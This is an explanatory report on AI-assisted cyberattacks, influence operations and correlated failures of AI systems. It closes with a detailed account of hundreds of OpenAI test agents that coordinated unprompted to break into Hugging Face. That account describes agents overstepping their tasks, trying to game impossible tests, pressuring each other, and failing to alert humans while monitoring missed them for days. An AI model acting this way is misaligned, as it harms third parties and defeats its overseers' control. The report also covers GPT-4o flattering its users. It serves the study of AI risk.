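Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as computing undergraduates. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

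A lead agent divided the work among many subagents that ran in parallel, and the harness saved target lists and results so that a later session could continue where the last one stopped. Thirteen other agents collected military and government documents from public websites on a fixed schedule, without supervision. Another set searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

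Anthropic writes that a shortage of working exploits and of people with the skill to use them once limited operations of this kind. This group reduced both shortages, but its members still intervened personally when an attack got inside a network. They concentrated this hands-on work on victims in China, although their agents also examined government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Perhaps they had time to follow up only some of what the agents found, or perhaps they had little interest in breaking into the networks outside China.

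Anthropic classifies the operation as espionage and notes that the documents the group collected matched a state's interests. The members' focus on Chinese victims fits that description less well. They could have been contractors, students building a reputation or criminals with several customers, and the published evidence does not show which.

The fastest theft in the report came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a company that supplies software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of session tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. (A session token is a string that proves a user has already logged in, and has nothing to do with the tokens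 of text that models read.)

That is a new corporate account about every 50 minutes. The attack reached many companies mostly because one break-in at a shared supplier gave access to them, and criminals exploited shared suppliers long before they had agents. The agents mainly added speed. Each company sets up its systems differently, so a person has to work out where the valuable data is before taking it. According to Anthropic, operators in these cases often did not understand the systems they had entered and left that work to the model.

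In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal found one approach that worked against an AI company and had agents repeat it against about thirty such companies in four days, with small changes for each.

Attacks in which AI agents acted more autonomously were not always more harmful. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. People also kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, especially which targets to attack and how to make money from the results.

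### Fake newspapers and a database of names

The same report describes an influence operation that Anthropic traced to a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news websites, each with fictitious journalists and a matching account on X. More than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying.

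The writing must have been cheap. At 2,000 tokens per article, the articles would total about 18 million tokens and cost about $450 at Claude Opus 4.7's price of $25 per million output tokens, excluding the cost of input tokens.

Few real people seem to have noticed the operation. Anthropic found little engagement with most of the articles and placed the operation in the second of six categories of reach, meaning that its content appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the network's own accounts. Anthropic closed the account early, so the network might have found readers if it had run longer. But the operations in the report that reached the most real people used existing state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic. These cases suggest that agents can produce almost any amount of propaganda, but that it is hard to get people's attention.

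According to Anthropic, a single French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and a database that identifies people can do harm even if few others see it.

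The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine with tens of millions of rows, combining the stolen files with data from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers. Anonymous websites let visitors search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

Data from separate leaks comes in different formats, with names and numbers written in different ways. Matching millions of such records and building a reliable search service would normally take a team of programmers, but Anthropic says one person did it. Anthropic doesn't report how many people used the service, but a single hostile visitor could put someone in danger. Anyone who copied the data can also put it online again.

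### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Individual cases tend to reach the public because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and about 67% used the model to develop malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Attacks that agents carried out from start to finish were therefore a small part of the misuse Anthropic analysed, at least until March 2026.

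Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56%. Users asked more often for help with tasks inside networks, such as finding accounts and extracting data, and somewhat less often for help with phishing or writing malicious software.

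The increase is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also chose these accounts from a larger set of banned ones because the accounts contained enough detail to classify, and users who ask an agent to carry out an attack probably leave more detail than users who ask a few questions. Separate accounts don't necessarily belong to separate people, since one man in Bangladesh who produced false news used 29. The scores measure how concerning the misuse was, and Anthropic does not offer them as predictions of whether an attack would succeed.

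Anthropic wrote in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In the 832 accounts, the user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in it. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, instead reports that the sophistication of AI-assisted attackers varies widely, depending on what the attackers themselves know.

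These findings may be compatible. Guru and colleagues mainly measured what people asked a model to do, and a beginner can ask for the same things as an expert. But an expert is better able to notice that the model has invented a result or missed a better route, as the professionals' performance against ARTEMIS suggested. If so, agents increase the number of people who can attempt an intrusion more than the number who can complete a difficult one.

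### Who finds and publishes the cases

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so its figures leave out attackers who run open-weight models privately and those whose requests look harmless. It chose the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, and states that they aren't typical. Anthropic uses its reports to advertise the power of its models and its work to prevent misuse, but it also discloses in them that criminals used its products successfully, which a company would not usually want to exaggerate.

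NorForge and other security companies earn money when businesses worry about attacks. Their evidence is also biased in another way, because it comes largely from attackers who fail to protect their own servers. Fagerland saw no obvious state operations on the open panels, and remarks that state attackers presumably know how to secure theirs. The visible attackers may therefore be less skilled than the hidden ones and succeed less often.

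Several companies have independently found similar attacks. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a campaign against targets that included Indonesia's foreign ministry. The same researchers had earlier described an attacker who combined Claude Code with DeepSeek, as the Cairn hacker apparently did.

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on three exposed servers that the security company TrendAI examined. On the first, a harness divided the work among 44 agents with different roles and tested the defences of at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. On the second, a person led the attack with help from a language model. On the third, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools, but still ran at least six campaigns between January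 and October. The three servers show no sign of a common owner, so attackers were evidently using AI to very different degrees at the same time.

Misattributing an attack can distort the argument about labour, because attackers differ in whether they could have hired people instead of using agents. A state agency probably could have, so its operations are little evidence of whether a shortage of workers had been holding it back. A lone hacktivist could not have hired a team, so an attack by one is better evidence that agents made up for a lack of workers. The Cairn case would be strong evidence of the same kind if a single person ran it, as Reuters reports. However, Fagerland sometimes calls the operator a group, and the number of people reading the control panels cannot be determined from the panels themselves.

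### Official counts

Government reports don't depend on one provider's customers, though they have other weaknesses. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

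Private researchers agree that the attacks are not novel. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. TrendAI wrote that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

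The Japanese figures count reports, and a report can arrive long after the breach. When a shared supplier loses data, many of its customers may have to report the same incident. News coverage can also lead companies to check their systems and find older intrusions. These effects could explain some of the eightfold rise, but they are less likely to explain all of it, because the British agency saw an increase over the same period and researchers found attackers' servers with Japanese targets on them. Observers think many of the October breaches involved AI, but a company that finds its data has been stolen usually can't tell whether a person or an agent took it.

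The British agency's advice is sound for any single organisation, but cheap attempts put those that don't follow it at greater risk, because an attacker who can afford to try 1,200 sites doesn't need to know which hundred have neglected their security. Better practice would make such searches less profitable. If it cut the Cairn operator's success rate from 8% to 0.8%, the same $5,000 would buy about 10 breaches, at $500 each, instead of 100. Whether that would deter the next operator depends on how much money an attacker can make from a breached shop, which none of the published records show.

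## Accidents in which many copies failed or acted together

The Cairn operator could try 1,200 sites because instructions that work for one copy of an agent work for all of them. Mistakes spread the same way. One of the largest failures of this kind involved ordinary software, not AI.

### One fault in every copy

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a new configuration file for Windows machines. The file was supposed to help Falcon collect information about possible new attack techniques, but an error in it made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes the file brought down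 more than 8.5 million machines, the figure given by The Stack, or about 109,000 a minute. The machines accepted CrowdStrike's updates automatically, so the file, unlike the Slammer worm, did not have to break into them.

CrowdStrike had relied on an automatic checker to approve files of this type and had not tested this one on real machines. It later promised to test updates better and give customers more control over when they arrive. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited for reports, about 85,000 machines would have crashed.

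A fault in an AI model's behaviour can be much harder to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model that most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

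The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The fault could have affected at most that many people, and many of them would have asked only for a recipe or a translation.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but asking users what they like is a poor way to detect flattery because users enjoy it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

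Copies that share a fault may make no more mistakes on average than people who err independently, but they make them all at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 clerks has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. If they read it independently, about 10 get it wrong, and hardly ever more than 25. If 1,000 copies of an agent share a single 1% chance of misreading it, they usually all get it right, but for about one rule in a hundred they all get it wrong. The average is 10 in both cases. The copies' mistakes are harder to work around, because if a clerk wrongly turns a customer away, the customer can try another clerk, but every other copy would make the same mistake.

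On the other hand, 1,000 identical mistakes are easier to notice than 10 scattered ones, and a single correction can fix them all. OpenAI's correction reached every user because GPT-4o runs on computers that the company controls. CrowdStrike had a good file available from 05:27, but some machines kept crashing before they could receive it. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers separate steps for repairing those machines. With agents, a correction changes only what they do next and cannot take back an email or a payment that a thousand copies have already sent.

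### Why a second vendor may add little variety

A company can protect itself against one developer's bad update by using models from several developers. This does less to prevent ordinary mistakes, because models from different developers often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers allowed for other differences. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they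 came from different companies.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since exam questions often include a wrong answer that tempts people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends heavily on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose. But whatever causes the agreement, a second opinion from another model won't catch a mistake that both models make.

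*Correlated Errors* also simulated a job market in which 20 firms ranked the same applicants, each using a model picked at random, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them randomly. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap does not measure error alone. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has a much worse chance at the other firms than the number of firms suggests.

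Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how strongly models' errors are correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means two models always fail together. Across 15 models from nine companies, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

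Averages over pairs can also hide the cases in which every model fails. If β is the share of questions that all the available models get wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more often than

1 − β.

In a larger test, all 67 models from 21 companies failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so β was about 5%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

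Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but those that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak ones from the same company. A buyer who chooses the best model from each vendor may therefore get less variety than one who chooses weaker models.

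Choosing models for their diversity helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. Most of the gains shown are small, such as 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. There the diverse groups also gave slightly fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. An agent about to do something irreversible could treat such disagreement among models as a reason to ask a person.

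People also make the same mistakes as each other. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers who worked separately on the same problem wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents, using various models and programming languages. Across a million test inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average. Having three programs vote reduced the average to 131, but it would have been less than one if the programs had failed independently.

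Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Adding a second vendor or programmer cannot fully make up for unclear instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Copies that share a fault can fail together without any contact. Agents can also coordinate. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents communicated with each other and jointly attacked Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could hack with some safeguards switched off, and it meant the agents to work separately.

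Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It analyses about 1,300 records of the agents' work during six days at OpenAI. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that was stuck on its task posted a request for help where others could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on this improvised board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents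 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were trying to get a passing score even on impossible tasks, and some began to look for useful information on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one of them found a weakness in the company's systems, and another confirmed it. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved at that point, and within hours the share rose to over 90% of the 533 agents then active. About 700 took part in total. They obtained some internal data and four private collections of code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

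Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would join an attack if they could. If OpenAI was running at least 20,000 agents, fewer than 4% of them took part, though most of the others never saw the board and so had no chance to join or refuse.

Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, including these:

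| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the test was scored | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain access or equipment that others could share | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the sorting and the researchers did not check it carefully, so small differences mean little. But most of these agents seem to have joined without being ordered to, because the attack might serve a goal they already had.

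A human organiser would have had to find, persuade and pay hundreds of skilled people, and even the Conti gang had trouble finding workers. People can gather quickly around a shared grievance, as in riots, but few people in a crowd know how to break into a company's network. The agents all had that skill and similar aims, and OpenAI was already paying to run them. The attack therefore shows how quickly existing copies can change direction, but not how quickly someone could assemble them.

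### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first request for help, an agent with the same task arrived on the board with far more of its computing budget left. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the group's main organiser. It gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board during the periods when it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this organiser.

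Even so, about nine-tenths of the assignments came from other agents. Different agents led most of the attack on Hugging Face, and members of the group specialised in particular parts of it. Only about 5% of the messages and files were explicit coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to wait. About half were used to share information or ideas, and a quarter to ask questions or make requests.

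The agents also developed rules. A task could have an "owner", and others could call for a "hold" or a "veto". In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began adding digital signatures to some of their messages.

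These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. The main organiser wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts". One group of agents blocked another's work for some time and ignored requests to pause. Coordination therefore took time and effort for this group too, although its members needed no training.

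Selfishness was much less of a problem than in human groups. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the effort to others, which Olson argued members of a large group will do. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. Others tried to recruit volunteers with little computing budget left, sometimes putting heavy pressure on them. One volunteer tried to delay, was told that its sacrifice would "save hundreds", and apparently went ahead.

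Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and took no part, and OpenAI describes others that tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many more noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. None tried to alert a human, and the researchers found at most six that considered it. If 700 people had each independently had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, there would have been a 99.9% chance that at least one would report it. The agents had no obvious way to report it, which may explain part of the difference, but they did not look for one.

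### Stopping the agents

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because of something outside their control. They included all eleven that the researchers ranked as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not explain the fall, because many ordinary members stopped at the same moment and the group had found little of use at Hugging Face.

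OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and the company stopped the test the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but they found one more version on 29 July. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

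OpenAI had never released the model's weights, so it could withdraw every copy by its own decision, whereas police who break up a criminal group have to find its members one at a time. But OpenAI did not act until 12 days after the first message on the board, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realise what those messages meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

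### Limits of a single incident

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI believes that their habit of contacting each other came from training in which agents were supposed to work in teams. Models without that training, or a mix of models from several companies, might behave differently. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their work. In a later test, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

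Some evidence suggests that agents also cooperate without permission outside hacking tests. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes what outside researchers believe was a separate group of OpenAI agents. These agents had permission to use the web, and left messages for each other on public sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. More than 100 of the messages concerned a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. But these agents apparently also came from OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is among other developers' agents.

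No one ran a single agent for comparison. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But the group did not achieve its main aim during the period they studied, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The investigation had its own problem with correlated errors. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing. The researchers caught several errors and noticed that their agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report.

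Finally, the agents used a large developer's computers, whereas most attackers would have to pay for or steal computing power. At the prices given earlier, 700 copies writing continuously would cost about $1,060 an hour with Kimi K2.6 and $5,300 with Claude Opus 4.7. The Cairn campaign is thought to have cost $5,000, which would run 700 copies for less than five hours even with the cheaper model. OpenAI's agents took more than two days from their first message to their first access to Hugging Face's systems, although the group was much smaller when it began.
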